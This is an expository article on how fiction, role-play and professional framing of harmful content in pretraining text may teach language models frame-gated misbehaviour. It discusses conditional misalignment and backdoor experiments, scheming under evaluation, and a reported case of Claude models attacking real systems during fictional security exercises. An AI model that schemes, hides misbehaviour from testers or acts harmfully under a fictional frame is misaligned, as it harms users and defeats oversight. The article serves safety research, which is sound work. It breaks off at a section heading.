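# Fiction, Role-Play and Professional Framing of Harmful Content in Pretraining Text

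## Pretraining, framing and the question of context-dependent misbehaviour

Large language models learn to write from trillions of words of existing text, and much of that text deals with harm. Novels portray murderers, security researchers publish working exploit code, and court records describe frauds in detail. A model may learn from such text only how people describe harm, or it may also learn to behave badly itself, perhaps only when a conversation resembles text in which bad behaviour was common.

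A short passage about a hospital bookkeeper planning a fraud could appear in a thriller, a fraud investigator's report or a how-to page with little change in wording. She will invent a supplier, bill the hospital every month for slightly less than the amount that needs a second signature, and approve the invoices herself. In the thriller, these are her private thoughts, and an auditor appears in the next chapter. In the report, the plan is followed by a recommendation that no employee should both enter a supplier and approve its bills. The how-to page changes "she" to "you" and includes no objection to the fraud.

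A model can learn the same facts about invoice fraud from any of these documents. The thriller also shows how a fictional fraudster thinks and talks, and the report shows how a professional writes up a crime. The how-to page is probably the most worrying, because its author gives harmful instructions to a reader who wants them, which is very close to what an assistant does when it complies with a harmful request.

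### The training stages

Developers build an assistant in stages, each starting from the network that the previous stage produced. In *pretraining*, the model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the loss

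$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that really came at position $t$. The loss is low when the model gave the real next token a high probability. Nothing in the formula marks a token as approved or condemned, so the bookkeeper's plan counts the same whether a novelist or an investigator wrote it down. But each prediction depends on the text before it, and that text usually gives away whether the document is a novel or a report.

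Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues documents. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models as generally not yet suited for specific, practical applications. Developers can get a rudimentary assistant from a base model by giving it a document that looks like a conversation with an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites an early version of this technique, in which the prompt contained fourteen earlier conversations with a helpful assistant and the model continued the pattern.

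The next stage is *midtraining*. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Midtraining data is typically more specialised than pretraining data, with more code, mathematics and instructions, but it still includes some general text.

*Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant. Developers supply conversations between a user and an assistant, and adjust the model's parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The *assistant persona* is the character whose lines the model learns to write in these conversations.

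*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the whole training sequence for a family of open models. The team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens and midtrained it on about 1.9 trillion, using the same next-token objective for both stages. It then trained separate copies by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour, in five areas such as search and tool use. Finally, it merged the copies into one model and trained that model on demonstrations.

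The stages of that recipe overlap somewhat. The midtraining data already included records of AI agents at work, in the chat format of the finished assistant, so the model encountered the assistant's role before post-training. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining text were also synthetic, or generated by models. Developers therefore partly choose the settings in which harmful content appears, rather than inheriting them all from human writers.

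*Fine-tuning* is a looser term for further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset. It is used in post-training and by researchers who want to test an idea about training text without doing a new pretraining run. They may fine-tune on chat transcripts in which the assistant itself does something good or bad. Or they may use *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which the model trains on generated articles, stories or reports. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have combined the two methods by training a base model on such documents and then on a small set of chat transcripts so that it could hold a conversation. A transcript in which an assistant helps falsify accounts shows an assistant misbehaving, whereas a novel about a dishonest bookkeeper contains no assistant. Applying results from transcripts to novels therefore requires an extra step of argument.

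### Frame, contrast, gating and spillover

A *frame* is the genre, speaker or stated purpose that surrounds a passage, such as a thriller, a role-play or an investigator's report. A *contrast* is a difference between frames in how often harmful content appears, or in how often the text endorses it. If $H$ stands for endorsed harmful content and $F$ for a frame, the contrast is the difference between $P(H \mid F)$ and $P(H \mid \text{not } F)$. A model can use this contrast to predict differently in each frame, and so perhaps to behave differently.

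An experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the contrast can matter. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Every request began with the name Michael, and the answers were names from an 1838 book that have fallen out of use. When prompts mentioned Michael, the fine-tuned model answered unrelated questions in a nineteenth-century manner only 8.1% of the time. The researchers then added 20,000 requests from James or Alice, answered with current bird names. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while the rate for other names stayed low.

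According to their explanation, the original examples left it unclear whether the old-fashioned manner belonged to Michael or to the task of naming birds, and the ordinary answers to James and Alice resolved the ambiguity. By the same logic, adding a lot of decent non-fiction to a training set could tie villainy more closely to fiction instead of diluting the villainy. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment used a single word as its cue, while genre shows throughout a document in its vocabulary, layout, tense and many other features.

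A *frame-gated disposition* is a tendency to misbehave that appears only or mainly when a certain frame is present. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

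*Spillover* occurs when behaviour learned from framed text spreads to contexts without the frame. If the poisoned recipes had also changed the answers about road trips, that would have been spillover.

### Knowledge, portrayal and disposition

Discussions of harmful training text often conflate *knowledge*, *portrayal* and *disposition*, which need separate tests. Knowledge of fraud lets a model explain an invoice scheme or spot one in a ledger. Portrayal is the ability to write a convincing dishonest bookkeeper in a story. Disposition is what the model tends to do when it acts for a user, for instance with access to a real hospital's accounts.

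*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) argues that a model trained to predict text about AIs with bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals. One commenter asked how a model could stay ignorant of deception, even if developers removed every trace of it from the training data. TurnTrout replied that this missed the point, because the model will learn that deception exists anyway, and the worry is that text in which AIs deceive might make the model itself deceive. Whether it does is an empirical question, but knowing about deception is different from being disposed to deceive, so a test of what a model knows about fraud cannot establish whether it would commit fraud.

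Portrayal is easier to confuse with disposition, since in both cases the model writes the harmful text itself. Marks and colleagues give an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt begins a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. The model has David write a lukewarm reference. It had to represent David's motives to continue the story, and his betrayal of Linda is no evidence that the model would betray a user.

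Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant to behave, builds on the same distinction. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions but not to performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own views, so playing a liar at the user's request does not count as lying. Anthropic also wants Claude's values to stay stable from creative writing to technical work, though training may not achieve this.

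Some evidence suggests that how a model portrays characters is not wholly independent of its own dispositions. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asked a range of leading models to play 800 fictional characters, and had a model deduct points for each lapse from character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons and 2.62 for villains, and the biggest drop came between flawed but well-meaning characters and selfish ones. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which discourages the traits a villain needs. They may be right, but comparing finished assistants cannot isolate that cause, and villains were also scarce in the collection they drew on. Playing a villain well is also weak evidence that an assistant will behave badly itself. The more informative cases for the question of gating are those where the harm extends beyond the story, such as when a user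 asks the fictional bookkeeper for advice and then needs to use it in real life, or when the model, still in character, pays a false invoice through a working payment system.

### Three possible outcomes

Suppose a model has trained on a large amount of text in which harm is common inside certain frames and rare or condemned elsewhere. The resulting misbehaviour may stay inside those frames or spread to ordinary use. It may also bear no lasting relation to the frames, either because the model never learned a tendency from the framed text or because post-training erased it.

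To tell these outcomes apart, an experimenter needs matched requests with and without the frame, and a comparison model whose training either left out the framed text or presented the same content in another frame. Without the comparison model, the experimenter cannot tell whether misbehaviour in ordinary use came from the novels or from a badly designed reward in post-training.

| Outcome | Misbehaviour inside the frame, against the comparison model | Misbehaviour outside the frame, against the comparison model |
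|---|---|---|
| Stays inside its frame | Higher | About the same |
| Spills over | Usually higher | Higher |
| No lasting relation to the frame | About the same | About the same |

The training stage at which a model is tested also matters. If a base model shows the gated pattern and the assistant built from it does not, post-training has removed the tendency, or at least hidden it from that test.

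Misbehaviour can spread beyond the context it was trained in and still be more common within it. Dubiński and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary questions, and to 65% when the prompt evoked a coding context. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern, in which even well-behaved training examples made models worse, mostly in the domain the examples came from. One small Llama model gave misaligned answers on a privacy test 31.2% of the time after training on privacy data and 13% of the time after training on safety data. Measuring how much of the behaviour occurs outside the training context is therefore more useful than a yes-or-no answer, which will often mislead.

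Misbehaviour that stays inside its frame is mostly a good outcome for ordinary users, but it makes safety testing harder. A developer who asks a model plain questions in an ordinary chat will see nothing wrong, because the behaviour appears only when a user happens to bring the right frame. Nobody planted the behaviour, so nobody has a list of frames to try. Pre-release tests can miss behaviour that depends on an unusual setting. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked real systems during security exercises with a fictional scenario. Anthropic had not anticipated this situation in its tests and thought it unlikely in ordinary use, though it did not trace the behaviour to pretraining text.

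A frame-gated disposition differs from a *backdoor* in its origin. An attacker inserts a backdoor by adding training examples that link a trigger to a chosen behaviour, so at least one person knows the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues say that conditional misalignment resembles a backdoor but that the model learns it incidentally. Ordinary training data can teach cue-dependent behaviour by accident. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found many such habits in leading models, most of them more silly than dangerous. For example, when asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues traced similar failures in an open model to accidental patterns in its post-training data.

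Scheming is a different problem from frame-gating. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. A scheming model has a reason to behave well under observation, so a clean test result may mean only that it has learned to hide better. Frame-gating requires no secret aim or concealment, so a tester who uses the right frame should see the behaviour as readily as any user. The two are hard to distinguish when the cue is that a prompt looks like a test. OpenAI found that its models took fewer covert actions when they wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, but a learned association with test-like prompts could produce much the same behaviour as deliberate pretence.

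## How harmful content is framed in pretraining text

A model can learn a frame-gated disposition from pretraining text only if the text contains a contrast between frames. Researchers have counted harmful web pages and counted pages by genre, but nobody appears to have published a count of harmful pages by genre. Anyone looking for the contrast therefore has to infer it from partial measurements.

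### Pages that discuss harm and pages that promote it

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) sorts 3 million web pages by how they treat harm. One million pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and a million each from C4 and FineWeb, two training corpora built by filtering Common Crawl. The paper labels a page *toxic* if it promotes harm, *topical* if it discusses harm without promoting it, and *safe* if it does neither. The labels cover five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as health disinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm.

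Whether a page is topical or toxic depends on its intent. Under illegal activities, Mendu and colleagues count tutorials on ethical hacking as topical and detailed guides to financial fraud as toxic, although both teach techniques that a reader could misuse. The fraud investigator's report on the hospital bookkeeper would be topical and the how-to page toxic, but the thriller doesn't clearly fit either category.

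| Corpus | Toxic pages, all harms | Topical pages, all harms | Topical pages per toxic page | Toxic, illegal activities | Topical, illegal activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.8 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 3.2 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 2.7 | 0.9% | 2.4% |

In the raw archive, pages that promote harm slightly outnumber pages that discuss it. In the two filtered corpora, pages that discuss harm are about three times as common as pages that promote it. The breakdown by type of harm suggests that this difference is not explained by filters removing harmful pages.

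Pornography accounts for most of the drop in toxic pages from Common Crawl to C4. Toxic sexual pages fall from 2.2% to 0.5%, because C4 excludes pages containing words on a blocklist. A fraud guide in polite English passes that kind of filter, and the toxic share for illegal activities hardly changes. Toxic pages for the four non-sexual harms add up to roughly 2.1% of the unfiltered Common Crawl, 1.9% of C4 and 3.4% of FineWeb, counting a page twice if it has two kinds of harm. About half of the increase from Common Crawl to FineWeb is self-inflicted harm, mainly pages on extreme dieting and suicidal ideation.

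Topical pages instead become more common because quality filters discard many shopping pages. This leaves a larger share of news, health and law, where authors discuss harm as part of their work. Mendu and colleagues checked this with a subject classifier that Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) built for *Data, Data Everywhere*. The classifier chooses among 27 subjects and is right about 78% of the time.

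Among pages that deal with harm, about 55% are toxic in Common Crawl, compared with 24% in C4 and 27% in FineWeb, which are both filtered. A model trained on a filtered corpus is still trained on the how-to page on invoice fraud, but with proportionally more investigators' reports alongside it. If the result of the bird-name experiment applies here, that contrast could lead the model to associate harmful advice more strongly with the how-to format.

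### How far to trust the labels

Mendu and colleagues produced the labels by giving GPT-4o a long prompt with guidelines and examples. To test the prompt, two experts labelled 491 pages by hand. They agreed with 87% of GPT-4o's toxic labels, and GPT-4o found 79% of the pages they considered toxic. For illegal activities both figures were 77%, but the test set had only 21 toxic pages of that kind. The toxic labels are probably less accurate on the open web, because false positives make up a larger share of them when toxic pages are rarer. Up to a third of the test pages were toxic, compared with about one in 25 in Common Crawl.

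The prompt was especially unreliable on pages that merely report harm, such as a news story quoting one person's hateful remarks about another. Mendu and colleagues attribute its weak results on hate and violence to these pages. In that category, 73% of its toxic labels were right and it found 61% of the toxic pages. They also trained a smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on the prompt's labels, and most of its false alarms were again reports. These errors are a problem for studying frames because a news report is a non-fictional frame in which harmful words appear without endorsement. Each report that a classifier marks as toxic makes the contrast between frames look smaller than it is.

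Estimates of how much harmful text a corpus contains vary greatly with the method. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that 0.01% of C4 is toxic according to a word list and 5.75% according to a classifier that flags a document if any sentence looks toxic. Mendu and colleagues' estimate for the same corpus, 2.1%, lies between the two. The ratios in the table are probably more reliable than the percentages, since a single method produced all of them.

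### Villain, narrator and author

The taxonomy also leaves out who is speaking. This hardly matters for a fraud guide, where the author addresses the reader directly. In a novel, a villain may recommend fraud and the narrator may relay the advice without comment, while the author may have written the book to show how fraud harms a hospital. In their summary of the categories, Mendu and colleagues make provision for art only in the case of artistic nudity, which they class as topical. A careful rater could call the bookkeeper's chapter toxic because it sets out a workable scheme, topical because it depicts a crime, or safe because it is a story.

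Older tools for scoring toxic language have the same problem in a cruder form. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) scored 100,000 sentences from BooksCorpus, the book collection used to train OpenAI's first GPT model, and classed 9.1% as toxic. The score estimates whether a comment is rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion, so it is poorly suited to judging a villain's dialogue. The tool also has labels for insults, threats and flirtation, and *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), written from a literary studies perspective, points out that a novel without such things would be rather dull.

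Toxicity classifiers can give harmless text a high score because of its style alone. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) lists harmless passages with extremely high toxicity scores, some of them literary or archaic, including one about a man hiring more census-takers than there are soldiers in the standing army. If a classifier scores old-fashioned prose as toxic, counts based on it will overstate the amount of harmful content in fiction, and part of the measured difference between fiction and other text will be an artefact of the classifier.

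There is some evidence that books contain a disproportionate amount of rude language. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models on the Pile, an open corpus, leaving out one type of source each time. Leaving out books, about 7% of the data, reduced toxic output more than leaving out any other source, including Common Crawl, which made up 27%. Leaving out Wikipedia increased toxic output. But many books are non-fiction, and rude language is a poor proxy for endorsed harm, since polite advice on defrauding a hospital would probably get a very low toxicity score.

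### How much fiction, forum talk and security writing there is

Counts of genre have improved a lot since 2025. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl into 24 formats. In *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, Burchell and colleagues (2025) labelled a separate web corpus by register, the linguists' term for a variety of text tied to a situation. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to find cybersecurity writing in FineWeb.

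| Kind of text | Share | Corpus and source | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9% | Cleaned Common Crawl, Wettig and colleagues | Short stories, novel chapters, poems, song lyrics |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | Cleaned Common Crawl, Wettig and colleagues | Comments and discussion forums |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | Cleaned Common Crawl, Wettig and colleagues | Sites such as Quora and Stack Exchange |
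| Tutorials | 3.6% | Cleaned Common Crawl, Wettig and colleagues | Recipes, courses, how-to guides |
| Interactive discussion | 6.5% | English part of HPLT v2, Burchell and colleagues | Discussion forums |
| Security writing | About 0.6% | FineWeb, Suryanto and colleagues | Any page on cybersecurity |
| Role-play | No count | | |
| Fan fiction | No count | | |

The creative writing figure includes poems and lyrics, so apart from labelling errors it is an upper limit on fiction in that sample. Those errors could matter because the category is so small. The classifier agreed with a much larger model on about 92% of the pages where that model was confident, and on about 80% in its worst category. Personal blogs make up 23% of the sample, so mislabelling a small fraction of them as creative writing would noticeably change that category's total.

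The share of fiction also depends on the developer's choice of quality filter. Wettig and colleagues applied two popular filters to the same sample. FineWeb-Edu, which favours educational pages, reduced creative writing to 1.3% and comment sections to 4.4%. DCLM-fasttext, which favours text resembling a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, raised them to 5.4% and 12.4%. The share of creative writing in "filtered web text" could therefore differ fourfold between two models. Neither filter was designed to address harm. Developers may also add books from other sources, which counts of web text don't include.

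Register counts are of limited help in estimating how much pretraining text is fiction, because none of the nine main registers is fiction. Burchell and colleagues label 18.1% of their English text as narrative, but Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), who worked with the same corpus in *Register Always Matters*, describe that class as news and blogs. News alone accounts for 404 billion of its 545 billion tokens. Frames are also often mixed, and nearly a quarter of the documents carry more than one label.

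In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, on twelve narrative features. One feature, focalization, is the degree to which a passage presents events through a particular character's perspective. The bookkeeper's private thoughts would score high on it, and the investigator's report would score low. Pages on crime and law scored high on conflict but quite low on focalization, so crime on the web is mostly described from the outside, which gives some support for a contrast between frames.

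Fiction is hard to separate from nonfiction in the same data, however. Reddit and Project Gutenberg, a library of older books, both scored high on focalization and conflict. A sincere first-person account of a grudge on Reddit may therefore look very much like a novel by these measures. Texts within creative writing also varied about as much as texts across the whole collection. Johnson and colleagues deliberately oversampled narrative passages, so their data cannot be used to estimate how much of Dolma is narrative or fiction.

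There is no usable number for role-play. Wettig and colleagues merged forums with comment sections because their labelling model could not reliably tell them apart, and role-play on a forum could be classified under that merged category or under creative writing. Fan fiction cannot be counted separately either, because it is included in creative writing. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that about half of the fiction requests people made to chatbots were for fan fiction and over a quarter were sexually explicit, and they think both figures are too low. These requests to finished assistants show which fictional frames users bring to a model, but not how often those frames appeared in its pretraining text.

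Security writing is easier to find because its vocabulary is distinctive. Suryanto and colleagues' classifier picked out about 125 million documents from FineWeb, containing 89.8 billion of its roughly 15 trillion tokens. They do not report how much of this is working attack code, defensive advice or news about breaches. In a much smaller set of documents that they chose by hand, material on offensive skills, such as penetration-testing write-ups and attack payloads, makes up about a quarter of the tokens, but a hand-picked set is weak evidence of proportions on the web.

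Pages that promote hacking may be fairly common compared with this professional text. Mendu and colleagues put hacking at about a third of the toxic material on illegal activities, which would be around 0.3% of FineWeb's pages. That is half the share of security writing as a whole, although the security figure measures tokens rather than pages, and some pages will be counted in both.

### The missing cross-count

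To find out whether fiction and non-fiction treat harm differently, researchers would have to fill in the following table for a training corpus. The existing figures don't separate its rows.

| | Fictional frame | Non-fictional frame |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotes harm or leaves it unopposed** | A thriller whose fraudster gets away with it and is admired for it. *No count.* | A how-to page on invoice fraud. *No separate count; toxic pages of both frames are 2.1% to 4.1% of the web samples.* |
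| **Condemns or opposes harm** | A thriller whose fraudster loses everything. *No count.* | An investigator's report recommending new controls. *No separate count; topical pages of both frames are 3.4% to 10.6%.* |

Let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts of text in the top row, fictional and non-fictional, and $c$ and $d$ the amounts below them. The contrast among texts that take a side on harm is

$$\frac{a}{a+c} - \frac{b}{b+d}.$$

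A large positive value would mean that fiction tends to endorse harm where non-fiction opposes it. A value near zero would give a model little basis for learning to associate endorsement with fiction. Even the bottom row is less certain than it looks, because topical pages include neutral ones, such as an encyclopedia article on the history of riots that discusses violence without necessarily condemning it.

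Most harmful web text is probably non-fiction. Creative writing is about 1.9% of the cleaned web text, and toxic pages are 3.9% of FineWeb. Even if every story, poem and song lyric were toxic, about half of the toxic material would still be something else. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and one figure counts tokens rather than pages.

This does not rule out a strong contrast, which depends on the rates within each frame. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of creative writing promoted harm. Fiction would then make up only about a tenth of FineWeb's toxic material, but the rate within fiction would be 20%, against 3.6% elsewhere. A model could learn a great deal from that difference. The missing cells would show whether the true rate is 20%, 2% or something else.

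Whether a text is fiction does not reliably indicate whether it condemns harmful behavior. Criminals in crime novels are commonly punished, and a story can make a cruel act more repellent than a news report does. Mendu and colleagues' examples of toxic pages include nonfiction, such as guides to buying drugs online and posts in communities that encourage anorexia.

Some professional writing fits neither row. A list of attack payloads may contain no words of approval or disapproval, and its legitimate purpose may be clear only from the site that hosts it. If a developer's text extraction drops the site name and the introductory notice, the training text contains only the attack code, without the frame that made the page respectable to a human reader.

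The punishment in a story can be separated from the crime in a similar way. Wettig and colleagues' definition of creative writing includes single chapters of novels, and a site may publish each chapter on its own page. If the bookkeeper plans her fraud on one page and the auditor arrives on the next, the model may receive the second page as an unrelated document or not at all. The chapter with the plan would go in the top row of the table if we counted by page, but the whole novel would go in the bottom row if we counted by book. The right unit for predicting what a model learns is probably the stretch of text it processes at once.

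Much of the labelling needed for a first attempt already exists. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) covers 24 trillion tokens of web text and includes labels modelled on Wettig and colleagues' formats, so a researcher could extract the creative writing and run a harm classifier over it. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) provides labels for over 3 billion documents. These record the type of content, with "creative" as one option, and also rate safety on a scale from safe to illegal. The labelling guidelines distinguish graphic violence from dangerous how-to guides, which would separate most gory thrillers from most fraud manuals.

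Cross-tabulating those two labels would take little computing, but it would not give the full table. "Creative" includes film reviews, and the English documents come mainly from PDFs and from web pages that an earlier filter had rated high quality. Commercial models sometimes refused to label the most problematic documents, so Idahl and colleagues labelled a small number by hand. None of their 18 properties records whether a harmful sentence belongs to a character, a narrator or the author, so someone would have to read a sample of the stories and judge whose side each one favours.

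## Why a next-token predictor ties harmful text to its frame

If thrillers and fraud reports treat harm differently, a model that identifies which one it is continuing will predict the text better than one that doesn't. Next-token training therefore pushes a model to link harmful text with its frame. A short calculation shows how strong that push is and how sharp the link should be.

### The frame as a hidden variable

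Take the point in the hospital document where the bookkeeper has worked out her scheme and a new paragraph is about to begin. Let $x$ be the text so far, $y$ the continuation and $f$ the frame. Few documents announce their frame outright, so the best forecast averages over the possibilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_f p(f \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, f)$$

The term $p(f \mid x)$ is the probability of each frame given the text so far. After a page of the bookkeeper's private thoughts, a thriller might get 90% and an investigator's report 2%. The term $p(y \mid x, f)$ is the probability of a particular continuation if the document has that frame. In a thriller she probably sends the first false invoice, while in a report the next paragraph probably recommends a new control. Multiplying the two terms for each frame and adding the results gives the continuation's overall probability.

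This is an identity of probability theory, true of any collection of documents. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses it to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. For instance, GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish" after reading that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. On this account, the model learns during pretraining to infer a hidden concept that runs through a whole document, such as the usual order of facts in a Wikipedia biography. It then makes the same kind of inference about the examples in a prompt. As the examples accumulate, the probability concentrates on one concept.

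Xie and colleagues proved this for an idealised corpus in which a simple random process generates each document and the model has learned the corpus perfectly. They also trained small networks on such synthetic text and found that the hidden concepts were crucial to the effect. Real web text is much messier, but the same reasoning applies to any hidden property that shapes a whole document, including its genre or the character who is speaking.

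In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to a corpus of Wikipedia and Reddit text. A few Reddit-like sentences in a prompt raise the probability that the source is Reddit, and the model may start to write like a Reddit user. The researchers point out that whoever writes the context therefore controls the estimate of the source. A user who writes like a thriller author will get more thriller-like continuations, whether or not they intended to.

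Real models may only approximate this averaging. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data doesn't matter. Roughly, if such a learner extends the data with its own predictions, its forecast should stay the same on average. So the formula is best read as the target that training pushes models towards.

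### What knowing the frame is worth

The benefit of the frame depends on how much uncertainty it removes. Let $H$ be the entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the continuation in bits. The benefit is the conditional mutual information between continuation and frame:

$$I(Y; F \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, F)$$

The first entropy is the uncertainty left for a reader who has only the text so far, and the second is the uncertainty left for one who also knows the frame. Castillo and colleagues prove that a model that ignores such a signal cannot get its average loss below the first entropy, while a model that uses it can reach the second. Their proof concerns a signal that reaches the model separately from the text, and such a signal adds nothing if the text already reveals the frame.

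Suppose the bookkeeper's plan is worded so neutrally that it could come from any kind of document, and that 20% of the documents containing it are thrillers. Thrillers continue harmfully, with more working details of the fraud, 60% of the time, and other documents do so 5% of the time. These numbers are invented.

A model that doesn't use the frame should forecast a harmful continuation with probability $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.16$ everywhere. Its average loss on this one question is about 0.63 bits. A model that uses the frame forecasts 60% in thrillers and 5% elsewhere, and its average loss is about 0.42 bits. Using the frame therefore lowers the average loss by about 0.21 bits per prediction.

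Using the frame lowers a model's expected loss by about 0.72 bits in a thriller and 0.08 bits in any other document. Both corrections matter for gating, because they make the model more likely to continue harmfully in a thriller and reduce its predicted probability of a harmful continuation elsewhere from 16% to 5%. On these numbers, the contrast between thrillers and other documents teaches a model both to write fraud in fiction and to avoid it elsewhere.

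If thrillers and other documents had harmful continuations equally often, the saving would be zero, however much harmful text the corpus contained. The average saving also shrinks when thrillers are rare. If they made up 2% of the relevant documents, close to the share of creative writing in ordinary web text, it would fall to about 0.03 bits. The saving within a thriller would still be about 1.5 bits, so a large model could well learn the pattern, but a small model might reduce its loss more by using its limited capacity for other patterns.

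### Why natural cues work by degrees

In ordinary pretraining, the model has to infer the frame from cues such as a chapter heading, past-tense narration or a detective's name. Suppose the plan comes with one cue that is nine times as likely in a thriller as in any other document. The odds that the document is a thriller rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of about 69%. The predicted probability of a harmful continuation is then $0.69 \times 0.6 + 0.31 \times 0.05$, or about 43%.

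| Evidence about the frame | Probability of a thriller | Forecast of a harmful continuation |
|---|---|---|
| One cue nine times likelier in other documents | 3% | 6% |
| No cue | 20% | 16% |
| One cue nine times likelier in thrillers | 69% | 43% |
| Two independent cues of that kind | 95% | 57% |
| Certainty that it is a thriller | 100% | 60% |

The forecast here rises gradually, and a single cue leaves it well below its maximum, whereas a switch would jump from 5% to 60% at some point. A real novel soon provides many cues, so after a chapter the model should assign its genre a probability close to 100%. The difference between a gradual rise and a switch therefore matters most for short or mixed texts, which include many user prompts. Real cues also tend to occur together, so a second one usually adds less than the table suggests.

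Weak cues also reduce training loss only slightly. If the cue appears in 45% of thrillers and 5% of other documents, a model that relies on it alone lowers its loss by about 0.05 bits, roughly a quarter of the reduction it would get if the genre were given.

The amount of text a model needs to identify a frame depends partly on how many frames are possible. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) shows that, in a simplified corpus where every document draws its words from one of $D$ topics, the context length needed to identify the topic grows with the logarithm of $D$. Identifying one of a thousand topics would therefore take roughly three times as much text as identifying one of ten. Real genres vary much more in how easy they are to distinguish than the topics in this simplified corpus do.

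The model's categories need not match the genres people use. If quotation marks and past-tense verbs distinguish thrillers from other documents well enough, training rewards the model for relying on those features. The model might then continue a witness statement full of quoted speech, or a sincere first-person account on Reddit, partly as if it were a thriller. Some of the behaviour learned from a frame could therefore spill over to documents that only partly resemble it.

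### What happens when base models continue harmful text

Mendu and colleagues checked whether real models behave like this by giving them document openings and examining the continuations. Their benchmark, HAVOC, contains 10,376 short snippets from the web pages they had sorted into safe, topical and toxic. Six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, each continued every snippet by 200 tokens.

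On average, the result was toxic for 9.6% of safe openings, 12.3% of safe or topical openings, and 76.2% of toxic openings. At first sight, this matches the mixture formula's prediction that text promoting harm leads to more such text.

The scoring makes the 76.2% figure hard to interpret, however. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label each opening alone, then the opening and continuation together. A toxic opening can cause the whole text to be labeled toxic, so a model that continued a fraud manual with harmless text could still be counted as having produced toxic output. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often models wrote something harmful, and the true rate could be much lower.

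The continuation seemed to matter in some cases, since about a quarter of the toxic openings no longer counted as toxic once the model had continued them. One of these openings urged the reader to send a man and his girlfriend a photo of a fake positive pregnancy test. A Gemma model followed it with a warning about the damage the lie could do, and the rater classed the response as topical.

The figures for the other openings mostly avoid this problem, because those openings were not labelled toxic. They are probably too high as estimates of ordinary behaviour, though, because Mendu and colleagues used a prompt to choose where to cut each snippet to maximise the risk of a toxic continuation. Some of the labels are also odd. In one case, a model followed a claim about microwaves and cancer with an irrelevant remark about how reserved European women are, and this counted as toxic.

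Even with better scoring, HAVOC would provide little evidence about frames themselves, because its toxic openings differ from its safe ones in subject, tone and purpose as well as genre. A model that only matched its prompt's tone would produce similar results. A more useful test would put the bookkeeper's plan, word for word, into a thriller, an investigator's report and a how-to page, and have the rater read only the continuation.

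### Putting labels on training documents

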